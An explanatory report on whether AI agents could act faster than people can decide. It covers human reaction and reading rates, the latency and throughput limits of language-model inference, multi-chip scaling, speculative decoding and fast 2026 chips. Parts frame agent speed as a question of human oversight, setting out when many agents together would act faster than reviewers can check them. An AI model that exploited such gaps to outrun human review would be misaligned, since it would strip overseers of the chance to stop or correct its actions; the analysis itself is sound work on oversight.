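# Could AI agents act faster than people can decide, and what limits their speed now?

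## What decision speed means and how fast people decide

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, and uses the results to choose the next ones. On its own, a language model only reads and produces text. Once a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service and runs it in a loop, its text can trigger actions. People use agents to write code, draft sales letters and book travel.

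How fast agents act matters mainly for control, because a person can stop or correct an action only if there is time to notice it, understand it and object. In financial markets, trading programs have for years acted faster than people can react. Whether agents could do the same more broadly depends on what "speed" means and on who would otherwise decide.

### The agent's loop

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a traveller's agent has to find another. The agent's software passes the cancellation notice to the language model, along with the traveller's instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It generates a short command to search for flights to the same city that day. The software runs the search, waits for the airline's server, and adds the results (say, eight flights) to the text the model will read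 next. One model call and the tool calls it triggers make up one step.

In the next step the model compares the eight flights with the traveller's calendar and sends a command to hold a seat on one. The airline's system replies that the seat costs $60 more. The traveller's instructions require approval for extra charges, so a third step sends her a message, and the loop stops until she answers. A fourth step pays, and a fifth reads the confirmation and ends the job.

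Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Latency is the time between an input and the response to it, and every part of the loop has one, including the traveller. The model's latency begins with the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. That wait was about half a second for a typical chat model in mid-2025, according to *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a team leader at the robot maker 1X. After that, the time to finish the reply depends on serial speed, which is how many tokens per second one running copy of the model generates, one after another. Throughput is the total output per second across all copies and users. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 users has a throughput of 500,000 tokens a second, but the traveller still receives only 50 tokens a second.

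### Four meanings of speed

"Speed" can mean reaction time (the gap between an event and the first action in response), the serial speed of thought (how quickly one mind or model gets through a chain of reasoning), the wall-clock time of a whole task, including waiting, or the combined action rate of many agents. An agent can be faster than a person on one of these measures and slower on another. The cancelled flight can illustrate this with some invented figures: five seconds for each model call, three seconds for each tool call, and ten minutes before the traveller looks at her phone.

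The agent has a slower reaction time than the traveller. Its first action starts five seconds after the notice arrives, while a traveller who hears the announcement at the gate can stand up within one second. But the agent's serial speed is much faster, since the model can process a 300-word list of flights within five seconds and she would need more than a minute to read it.

Whether the agent or the service desk is faster in wall-clock time depends on the queue. The agent needs a little under 11 minutes, ten of which are the traveller's own delay. If there is no queue, she might walk over to the desk and have a new ticket in five minutes. Doubling the model's speed would save only about 12 seconds, so the desk would still be faster. If the queue is an hour long, the agent is faster.

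If all 150 passengers have an agent, the airline's booking system receives 150 searches and 150 requests to hold a seat within about 16 seconds. Two staff members spending five minutes on each passenger can rebook 24 people in an hour.

### How fast people react and choose

People's fastest deliberate responses come when they expect a single signal and have only one permitted reply. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and mouse. They estimated that detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds and moving the finger took most of the rest. Earlier large studies reported averages from 233 to 397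 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues think slower equipment may explain part of the spread. In all these experiments the participants knew what to do before the signal came, so the results show roughly the minimum time a person needs to act but little about how long deciding takes.

Choosing takes longer. In the early 1950s the psychologist William Edmund Hick timed people as they pressed the key that matched whichever lamp had lit up, and varied the number of lamps. The result, now known as Hick's law, appears in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* as a simple formula, here with the logarithm in base 2:

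reaction time = a + b log2(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is a fixed delay, and b is the extra time for each bit of information. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Adding 1 to n accounts for the person's uncertainty about whether to respond at all.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human information rates by two biologists at Caltech, put performance in such experiments at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 200 milliseconds. Setting a at 31 milliseconds then reproduces the 231 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues measured for one option. With two options the formula gives 31 + 200 × 1.58, or about 350 milliseconds. With eight it gives 31 + 200 × 3.17, or about 665. Four times as many options cost less than twice the time. (The constants come from different experiments,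 so these are illustrations and not measurements.)

Practice weakens the law. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded just as quickly when they had more choices. The law also describes simple choices among lamps and keys, where each option is obvious at a glance. Someone choosing among eight flights has to read about them first, which takes far longer than two-thirds of a second.

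People also seem to choose one thing at a time. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed experiments that present two signals in quick succession, each with its own response. The shorter the gap between the signals, the slower the second response. At short gaps, presenting the second signal 50 milliseconds earlier often makes the person take almost 50 milliseconds longer to answer it. Pashler attributes this to a bottleneck in choosing actions. A person can perceive the second signal while still busy with the first, but cannot start choosing the second response until they have chosen the first. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* puts the delay at several hundred milliseconds.

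Psychologists disagree about whether this bottleneck is built into the brain. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes rival accounts in which working on one task at a time is a strategy, and people with enough practice and incentive can do a spoken task and a manual task together with very little loss of performance. These are simple, drilled responses, so the exception probably doesn't help much when someone has to judge a stream of unfamiliar requests.

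*The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, an undated essay by a chief executive, describes running between five and twenty agents at once. Each agent finishes in a couple of minutes and comes back for a decision. Twenty agents on a two-minute cycle would need an answer every six seconds, but the writer reports coping with about half a dozen agents on a good day. The writer attributes this limit to Pashler's bottleneck, while admitting that this stretches laboratory work on reflexes. A more useful idea in the essay is fan-out, a ratio that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2004: the time an agent can work usefully without attention, divided by the time a person must spend on it. If an agent can work for two minutes unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can run four agents.

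People spend much of that attention on reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. At the non-fiction rate, about four words a second, a 500-word explanation of an agent's proposed action takes about two minutes to read. Reading aloud is slower, at 183 words per minute by Brysbaert's estimate. Zheng and Meister give 160 words per minute as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation and 120 as the speed of an advanced typist.

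### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to put all such activities on one scale. They conclude that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the measure as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the person presses it does not.

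A typist who types two words a second, at five characters a word, produces ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on that predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters.

People reach the same figure in tasks that don't require fast fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a champion who inspects it for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second.

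One popular objection to this number is that people with photographic memory take in information faster. Zheng and Meister answer with the example of an artist who draws cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if he drew 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits over 45 minutes, or 4 bits per second.

A better objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting them would produce a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which include approving or overruling an agent.

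Researchers also disagree about whether bits per second is the right unit. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming, who objected that the theory behind channel capacity assumes a sender who can encode long runs of messages efficiently. A person responding to one lamp at a time cannot do that. If Laming is right, the bit rate can still describe performance, but it is not evidence of a fixed channel in the brain.

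The figures are imprecise. Zheng and Meister's survey gives rates from about 5 bits per second for choice reactions to 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39 and listening to speech at 13, largely because the speech figure includes redundancy that the listening figure removes. Its range for reading, 28 to 45, assumes faster reading than Brysbaert found; at Brysbaert's 238 words per minute and 1 bit per character, the rate would be about 20. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that selects what to attend to. These figures are best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate for conscious work on a well-defined task.

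### Why a token is not a thought

*Ultra Instinct* compares this figure directly with a model's output. It equates 10 bits per second with one token per second, on the grounds that a token from a vocabulary of 1,024 carries 10 bits. By that reckoning, a model that generates 50 tokens a second is 50 times as fast as a human mind.

The comparison fails partly because such a token carries the full 10 bits only when all 1,024 possible tokens are equally likely, which they are not in ordinary text. Zheng and Meister warn against the same mistake with keyboards, where counting the keys greatly overstates the information in each keystroke.

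A bigger problem is that their measure counts only what changes the outcome, whereas most of a model's tokens may be working notes. Picking one of eight equally likely flights conveys 3 bits, whether the model writes 20 tokens first or 2,000. If it writes 2,000 at 100 tokens a second, the choice takes 20 seconds and the rate is 0.15 bits per second. A traveller who spends a minute on the same choice manages 0.05. Both rates are far below 10 bits per second, and neither reflects how much work went into the choice. No one knows how many tokens a human thought is equivalent to, either. People recognise a face without putting anything into words, and a model can write several paragraphs to reach a conclusion that a person would find obvious.

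People and AI agents can be compared by how long they take to do the same task to the same standard. The comparison can be quite direct when actions are easy to count, as in the strategy game StarCraft. Professional players reach 1,000 actions per minute in the most intense battles, and Zheng and Meister note that programs may play against people in tournaments only if their action rate is capped at a level humans can sustain.

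### What it would take to outpace people

The measures so far describe one person, but organisations make many decisions too. An airline's duty manager might take an hour to decide whether to put on an extra flight. A company can spend weeks approving a new supplier, and a legislature often needs months to pass a law. Much of that time is spent collecting information, waiting for meetings and getting signatures. An agent that takes ten minutes to make a decision would be far too slow to replace a driver who has to swerve, but it would be much faster than a company's purchasing department.

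| Measure | Human rate to beat | An agent outpaces people when |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | About 0.2 seconds for one expected signal; roughly 0.35 to 0.7 seconds for a simple choice among two to eight options | its first useful action comes sooner after the event than that of a person who is ready and watching |
| Serial speed of thought | About 4 words a second reading, 2 to 3 speaking or typing | it reasons through the same problem to the same standard in less time, leaving out waits for tools |
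| Wall-clock time | Seconds to hours for one person, hours to months for an organisation | it finishes the whole task, with waiting and corrections, before whoever would otherwise have done it |
| Combined action rate | One decision at a time for each person | all the agents together take actions that matter faster than the people responsible can review them |

The threshold for combined action rate is the easiest to cross, because no single agent has to be quick. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each action can check 120 in an hour, so she cannot keep up with 200 agents that each act once an hour.

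## Why a language model takes seconds to make a decision

The five seconds per model call in the cancelled flight example was an illustrative figure, but real calls also take seconds, and sometimes most of a minute. The delay comes partly from the hardware, which has to move a huge amount of data for every token, and partly from the number of tokens the model writes before it acts.

### Reading the context, then writing the reply

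A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted and which are arranged in layers. To process a token, the chips turn it into a list of numbers, multiply that list by the first layer's weights, feed the result into the next layer, and so on through the last layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token.

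A call starts with prefill, in which the model processes all its input: the traveller's instructions, the list of tools and the eight flights. This text already exists, so the chips can work on every token at once. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as parallel work that is often limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Prefill also fills the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for each token, so that the chips don't have to process the whole context again for each new token.

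Prefill processes text much faster than the model writes it. Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 70 billion weights and a context of 10,000 tokens, that makes 1.4 × 10^15 operations. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, would need roughly 0.35 seconds at half their peak rate. Writing 10,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second would take 100 seconds.

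The time to first token includes prefill, the trip across the network, authentication and any time in a queue, according to *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards. Prefill takes most of that time when prompts are short and users are few, but queueing may take longer than prefill on a busy service. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives typical targets of 0.5 to 2 seconds for chat and under 0.2 seconds for coding and voice.

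In the next stage, called decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, since the fast memory next to the processing units holds only a tiny fraction of them.

Reading the model's weights from memory takes most of the time. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), an essay by a programmer who wrote software for running these models, calculates the reading time for a model with about 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each. The chip must read about 14.2 gigabytes (GB) of weights for every token. A gaming card that reads 1,008 GB a second needs at least 14.1 milliseconds to do this, and the programmer's own software took about 15.4. The arithmetic would take far less time, because chips can do many operations for every byte they read. Faster arithmetic alone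 therefore wouldn't shorten the wait much, and memory has improved more slowly. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read from memory, rose only 17-fold.

The calculation gives only a minimum. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed decode on four Nvidia chips whose memory bandwidth differed more than tenfold. The faster a chip's memory, the more its tokens cost, which is the opposite of what we would expect if bandwidth were all that mattered.

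A longer context means a larger key-value cache to read for each token, which matters for agents that carry a long history from step to step. In one example from 2025, generating each token with a model of 123 billion weights requires reading 244 GB of weights, plus 36 GB of cache when the context is 100,000 tokens long.

### Why throughput grows more easily than serial speed

A company that buys a second set of chips can run a second copy of the model and serve twice as many users, but each user still gets tokens at the same speed. The company can also produce more tokens in total from the chips it already has by batching, in which the chips read each weight once and use it for many users' tokens before reading the next.

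*Human-Less LLM Serving* shows that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, has enough arithmetic capacity to produce on the order of 10,000 tokens a second with a 7-billion-weight model. A single user can get only about 145, because the chip takes 7 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. Batching uses the idle capacity to serve other users.

Batching slows the response to each user. Each request adds its own cache, and in models that activate only some of their weights for each token, a larger batch activates more of them. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the batch from 1 request to 256 raised the time per token more than 3.5-fold, though throughput still rose up to about 70-fold.

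Handling many requests at once can make a model miss its deadlines. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model on one chip and gave it 45 seconds for each answer, including its reasoning. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the chip's total output tripled, but each answer's speed roughly halved. Answers also started later, so the 45 seconds left time for about 600 tokens instead of 1,500. The share of answers that arrived on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

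### Why adding chips eventually slows a model down

Several chips can also share the work on a single token, which does raise serial speed. How far this goes is the subject of Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a mathematical model from the research group Epoch AI. It starts with one chip:

token latency = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Token latency is the time from one token to the next, and serial speed is 1 divided by token latency. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds, where N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds, where b is the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together) and C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The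 chip can do both at once, so token latency is the longer of the two times.

A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. An H100 with a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes (TB) a second would read those weights in 42.4 milliseconds, which gives 24 tokens a second. (A real H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so the weights wouldn't fit; the single chip is a starting point.) The arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the number of requests, b, reaches pC/2B, or about 300. Up to that point, according to the formula, the operator can add users without slowing anyone down. Total throughput climbs from 24 to about 7,100 tokens a second, and each user still receives 24.

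With G chips, each reads only its own share of the weights, so the reading time falls to pN/GB. But each chip then has only part of every result, and the chips have to combine their parts before they can go on. Erdil assumes that they do this r times in each of L layers, and that passing data from one chip to the next takes a time h. The best way to cut up the weights has about √G chips taking part in each exchange. If they form a ring and pass the data round twice, an exchange takes 2(√G − 1) hops. At a batch size where arithmetic doesn't hold things up, this gives:

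token latency = 2Lrh(√G − 1) + pN/GB

As G grows, communication takes longer and reading takes less time. One more chip adds about Lrh/√G of communication and saves about pN/(G²B) of reading. At first the saving is much larger, but it also shrinks much faster. The best number of chips is where the two are equal:

G = (pN / LrhB)^(2/3)

For the 70-billion-weight model, Erdil uses 80 layers, 4 exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond (a millionth of a second) per hop. Their product, Lrh, is 0.32 milliseconds. Dividing 42.4 by 0.32 gives about 133, and raising that to the power of 2/3 gives 26 chips.

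| Chips | Communication per token | Reading weights | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 12.3 ms | 82 |

A hundred chips are hardly faster than eight, and 400 are slower. Even at the number of chips that runs fastest, the chips spend more time communicating with each other than reading from memory.

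Measurements by Taneja and colleagues fit Erdil's formula quite well. An 8-billion-weight model took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one chip and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. Communication took up 30% of the time on eight chips, or about 13 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. The formula gives 15 microseconds per layer for eight chips.

The optimum of 26 chips depends heavily on the network, though. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of hardware limits from Nvidia's research arm, uses nearly the same equation but assumes that a whole exchange among more than 16 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, regardless of how many there are. Erdil's version gives about 8 microseconds for 26 chips and 21 for 128. Under the Nvidia study's assumptions, which also include smaller weights, 128 chips run a 70-billion-weight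 model at around 2,000 tokens a second.

Current software is far from that. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary for general readers, reports that one standard method of combining results on an eight-chip H100 machine takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. Erdil's more detailed model assumes a faster method with a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds, plus 4 microseconds to start each round of computation. Over 320 exchanges, these delays would add about 3.5 milliseconds per token to the worked example and cut its speed from 235 to about 130 tokens a second. So 235 is optimistic for the hardware Erdil describes, but it isn't a fixed limit, because engineers can move the optimum by speeding up the links between chips.

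### The effect of model size, memory and cost

Putting the best number of chips back into the formula gives the lowest possible latency. When that number is large, it is approximately:

minimum token latency ≈ 3 (Lrh)^(2/3) (pN/B)^(1/3)

When a model runs across multiple chips, its serial speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth raises the speed by about 26%, whereas halving the time per hop raises it by about 59%. On a single chip, doubling the bandwidth doubles the speed.

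Larger models are slower because they have more weights to read and usually more layers to go through. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, N. The layers then contribute a factor of N^(1/6) to the latency and the weights a factor of N^(1/3), which multiply to N^(1/2). Serial speed is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed.

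The results of Google's 2022 tests of its PaLM models closely match this rule. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so their total size is a poor guide to their speed.

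In the simple model, generating tokens at the lowest possible latency uses about three times as much chip time per token as generating them at the lowest possible cost. In the worked example, 26 chips working for 4.3 milliseconds use about 111 chip-milliseconds per batch, which is 2.6 times the 42 used by a single chip. Erdil calls the threefold figure unrealistic because it assumes that links between chips can carry any amount of data at once. Real links have limited capacity, so operators who want speed have to use smaller batches to reduce the data sent, and fewer users then share the cost of the chips.

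### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding loosens the constraint that a model must generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, just as it reads a prompt in prefill. The chips therefore read the large model's weights once for the whole group.

The software accepts each guess with probability min(1, P/Q), where P is the large model's probability for that token and Q is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it throws away the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected version of the large model's distribution. In theory, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself.

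If the draft model makes k guesses and each has the same chance a of being accepted, a round produces (1 − a^k)/(1 − a) tokens on average. With four guesses and an 80% chance, that is 2.95 tokens. If one pass of the draft model takes an eighth as long as one pass of the large model, four guesses and a check take 1.5 times as long as an ordinary token, so the speed nearly doubles. If the draft model takes three-eighths as long, the speed increases by only about 18%.

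Both ratios come from *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the technique in software that companies use to serve models. The lower ratio was for a 70-billion-weight model and the higher one for an 8-billion-weight model, for which it's hard to find a draft model that is much smaller and still guesses well. The paper also tested a variant that adds prediction layers to the large model instead of using a separate draft model. This variant made the 8-billion-weight model 1.73 times as fast for a single request but only 1.21 times as fast for a batch of 128, because a busy chip has little spare capacity for checking guesses that turn out wrong. The paper's simulations suggest that switching between methods from token to token could make generation 4.9 times as fast.

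*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) also found that counting accepted guesses overstates the gain, because the model advanced by about 2.4 to 2.6 tokens per pass but its speed rose by a smaller factor. Erdil's estimates for a 70-billion-weight model are inconsistent. The text gives a gain of 66% at a fixed cost, but the recommended setups go from 69 to 95 tokens a second at nearly the same cost, a gain of 38%. It is reasonable to expect a speed-up of up to twofold for large models that aren't too heavily loaded.

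### How long one decision takes

The time a model takes to choose an action follows from these two phases:

decision time = time to first token + tokens generated / serial speed

The generated tokens include any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The table shows three replies at three serial speeds and assumes the first token takes half a second. The third speed is the optimum from Erdil's example.

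| Reply | Tokens | At 50 tokens/s | At 100 tokens/s | At 235 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short command to a tool | 40 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s | 0.7 s |
| Brief comparison of eight flights | 450 | 9.5 s | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Long chain of reasoning | 5,000 | 100.5 s | 50.5 s | 21.8 s |

At 100 tokens a second, the wait for the first token takes up more than half the total time for the short command, so a shorter queue would help more than a faster chip. The wait is only a small part of the total time for the long chain of reasoning. Even half a second is about twice as long as a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

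Published speeds don't always fit the formula. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services, defines output speed in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* as tokens per second over the whole request, including the wait for the first token. Putting that number into the formula would count the wait twice. A reasoning model's first token is usually part of its reasoning rather than its answer, so the company separately measures the time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning.

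Tests on real systems support the idea that output length affects response time most. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), a small case study, response time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens generated when the model reasoned step by step, and showed no significant link with input length. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) reports the same pattern for long reasoning with an 8-billion-weight model on a gaming graphics card. Neither result rules out a noticeable prefill delay when an agent has a very long context and writes a short reply.

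Reasoning can make a model's output many times longer. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on engineering tasks. One model generated 21 times as many tokens when reasoning, and two others took more than ten times as long to respond. The added time varies between services. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), which tested agents on looking up financial data, reasoning raised OpenAI's median response time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds but added only about 20% for Anthropic's Claude and Google's model. With reasoning on, all three took 25 to 45 seconds per query. These times can't be used to check the formula, because they include looking up the data and the providers count reasoning tokens differently.

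Skipping the reasoning saves time but can make the decision worse. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, decide what to do with simulated laboratory samples. Low-effort reasoning cut the average loss from bad decisions by 79%. Higher effort did not detectably reduce the loss further, but it raised the slowest response times (the 99th percentile) from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

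They then set a deadline of 2.1 seconds, after which the system rejected the sample automatically. The late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens were the most valuable, and none met the deadline. The samples were synthetic, and a larger model showed no clear effect. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model that can choose how long to reason will tend to be slowest on the cases where reasoning helps most. An agent's average decision time may therefore be a poor guide to its speed on difficult decisions.

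### Why gigahertz chips don't think millions of times faster

According to a popular argument, an AI should think 10 million times faster than a person. The figure comes from dividing the speed of a chip, about a billion clock cycles per second (1 gigahertz), by the firing rate of a fast neuron, about 100 times per second.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more careful comparison of transistors and neurons. It supposes that replacing one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, which would still leave the machine 10,000 times faster than a brain. The supplement presents this as what physics allows, not as a description of current models.

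Current language models work far more slowly than the clocks of the chips they run on, as Erdil explained in an earlier essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A clock cycle lasts about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), too short for a chip to do anything useful. On an A100, fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and from the next one 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers must do at least two such multiplications per layer, one after the other, so it needs about 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

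An A100 running at 1.41 gigahertz goes through 28 million cycles in the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce one token. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires twice in that time. The chip's apparent 10-million-fold advantage has disappeared because each token takes so many cycles. Even at 4.3 milliseconds per token, as in the 26-chip example, an H100 goes through more than 7 million cycles per token.

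This doesn't make a token equivalent to two neural spikes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the time between spikes isn't the time a thought takes. Neither number measures how long it takes to solve a problem, so their ratio can't measure relative speed of thought.

Erdil also argued that current models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which is similar to an H100 and enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This part of the argument is weaker, because a brain can't use its capacity to run a language model, and raw capacity doesn't determine who finishes a task first. The commenter who made the point about spikes also calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, which, quality aside, is at least 100 times what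 an average developer writes unaided. Replying to comments, Erdil accepted that AI can think faster than people, but not 10 million times faster, and insisted that any comparison has to account for the quality of the work.

The same discussion also covered whether future hardware could get close to the 10,000-fold figure. An engineer who works on AI chips suggested that a machine could have a dedicated circuit for every weight, so that it never had to fetch weights from memory. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil replied that signals would need time to cross such a large machine, and that each layer would still have to wait for the one before it. The engineer proposed splitting the machine into thousands of small chips with optical links, which would keep the clock fast but wouldn't remove the travel time. The main limit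 would then be how quickly one part of the machine can pass its results to the next, as in Erdil's 26-chip example.

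## Faster chips, faster service and what speed costs

In May 2026 the leading models still ran at 30 to 60 tokens a second for most users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60, based on spot checks that vary a good deal over time. By August OpenAI was offering a few customers up to 750 tokens a second. The increase came from chips that keep a model's weights next to the circuits that use them. Better software has since brought part of the gain to ordinary chips.

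### Keeping the weights on the chip

The usual AI chip, a graphics processor (GPU), keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips beside it. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, build a type of memory called SRAM into the processor. A processor can read SRAM much faster but has room for far less of it.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive. Nvidia now makes Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 Groq chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an industry conference, each chip holds about 500 megabytes, and the rack can read 40 petabytes (40 million gigabytes) a second. That works out at about 156 terabytes a second per chip, so a chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes.

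The drawback is that each Groq chip has little memory. A model with 31 billion weights at one byte each needs about 62 of them to hold its weights. One of Nvidia's newest GPUs, the Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for nine copies of those weights. Even at half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would fill about 1,000 Groq chips, or four racks, with almost no room left for the key-value cache.

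Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps dated notes on model speeds, reports that its 2024 chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory. Results can move across the wafer without going through links between separate chips. A trillion-weight model would still need at least 12 wafers.

On-chip memory helps much less with prefill, which is usually limited by arithmetic, so vendors now split the work. GPUs process the prompt, fill the key-value cache and send it to the on-chip-memory machines, which generate the reply. Nvidia designed the Groq rack to work this way with its Rubin GPUs. On December 1, 2026, Cerebras announced a multiyear agreement with Nvidia to pair Nvidia's current GPU racks with Cerebras systems, with newer machines from both companies to follow in 2027. CNA's *Cerebras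 shares surge on Nvidia tie-up to speed up AI agents* describes the deal as aimed at the premium end of the market.

### The speeds of 2026

OpenAI launched its fastest service, Ultrafast, as a limited preview on August 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no method for working out how many requests reach these maximums.

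Smaller models had already run faster than this. Cerebras was running a 70-billion-weight model at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which wrote 1,000 tokens a second but was a cut-down version of its coding model. When Willison asked both versions to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the slower one drew a much better pelican. Ultrafast gave customers OpenAI's most capable model of the time at such speeds. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says the speed involves no loss of quality.

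The Groq rack is faster still, on a much smaller model. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, given a context of 100,000 tokens. The figure is the median of 50 requests, which the testers sent one at a time to a private, pre-release service. The next-fastest service ran at 870 tokens a second, but it was public and was also handling other customers' requests. NVIDIA (2026) advertises the result as a fourfold lead without mentioning that difference. Nvidia also showed the same model on stage running at 10,996 tokens a second, a figure its own speaker described as self-reported.

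At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes about 291 microseconds. Reading the weights takes about 3 microseconds, even if the model uses only the minimum 62 chips. On-chip memory has therefore almost eliminated this delay, which dominates decode on a single GPU. The remaining time is probably spent mostly on passing results between chips and layers and on processing the long context, so faster memory would hardly help.

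Amazon followed in December, also with a limited preview. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Amazon's coding model Ergo writes just over 400 tokens a second on the company's ordinary AI chip and up to 2,200 when a chip with on-chip memory takes over decode.

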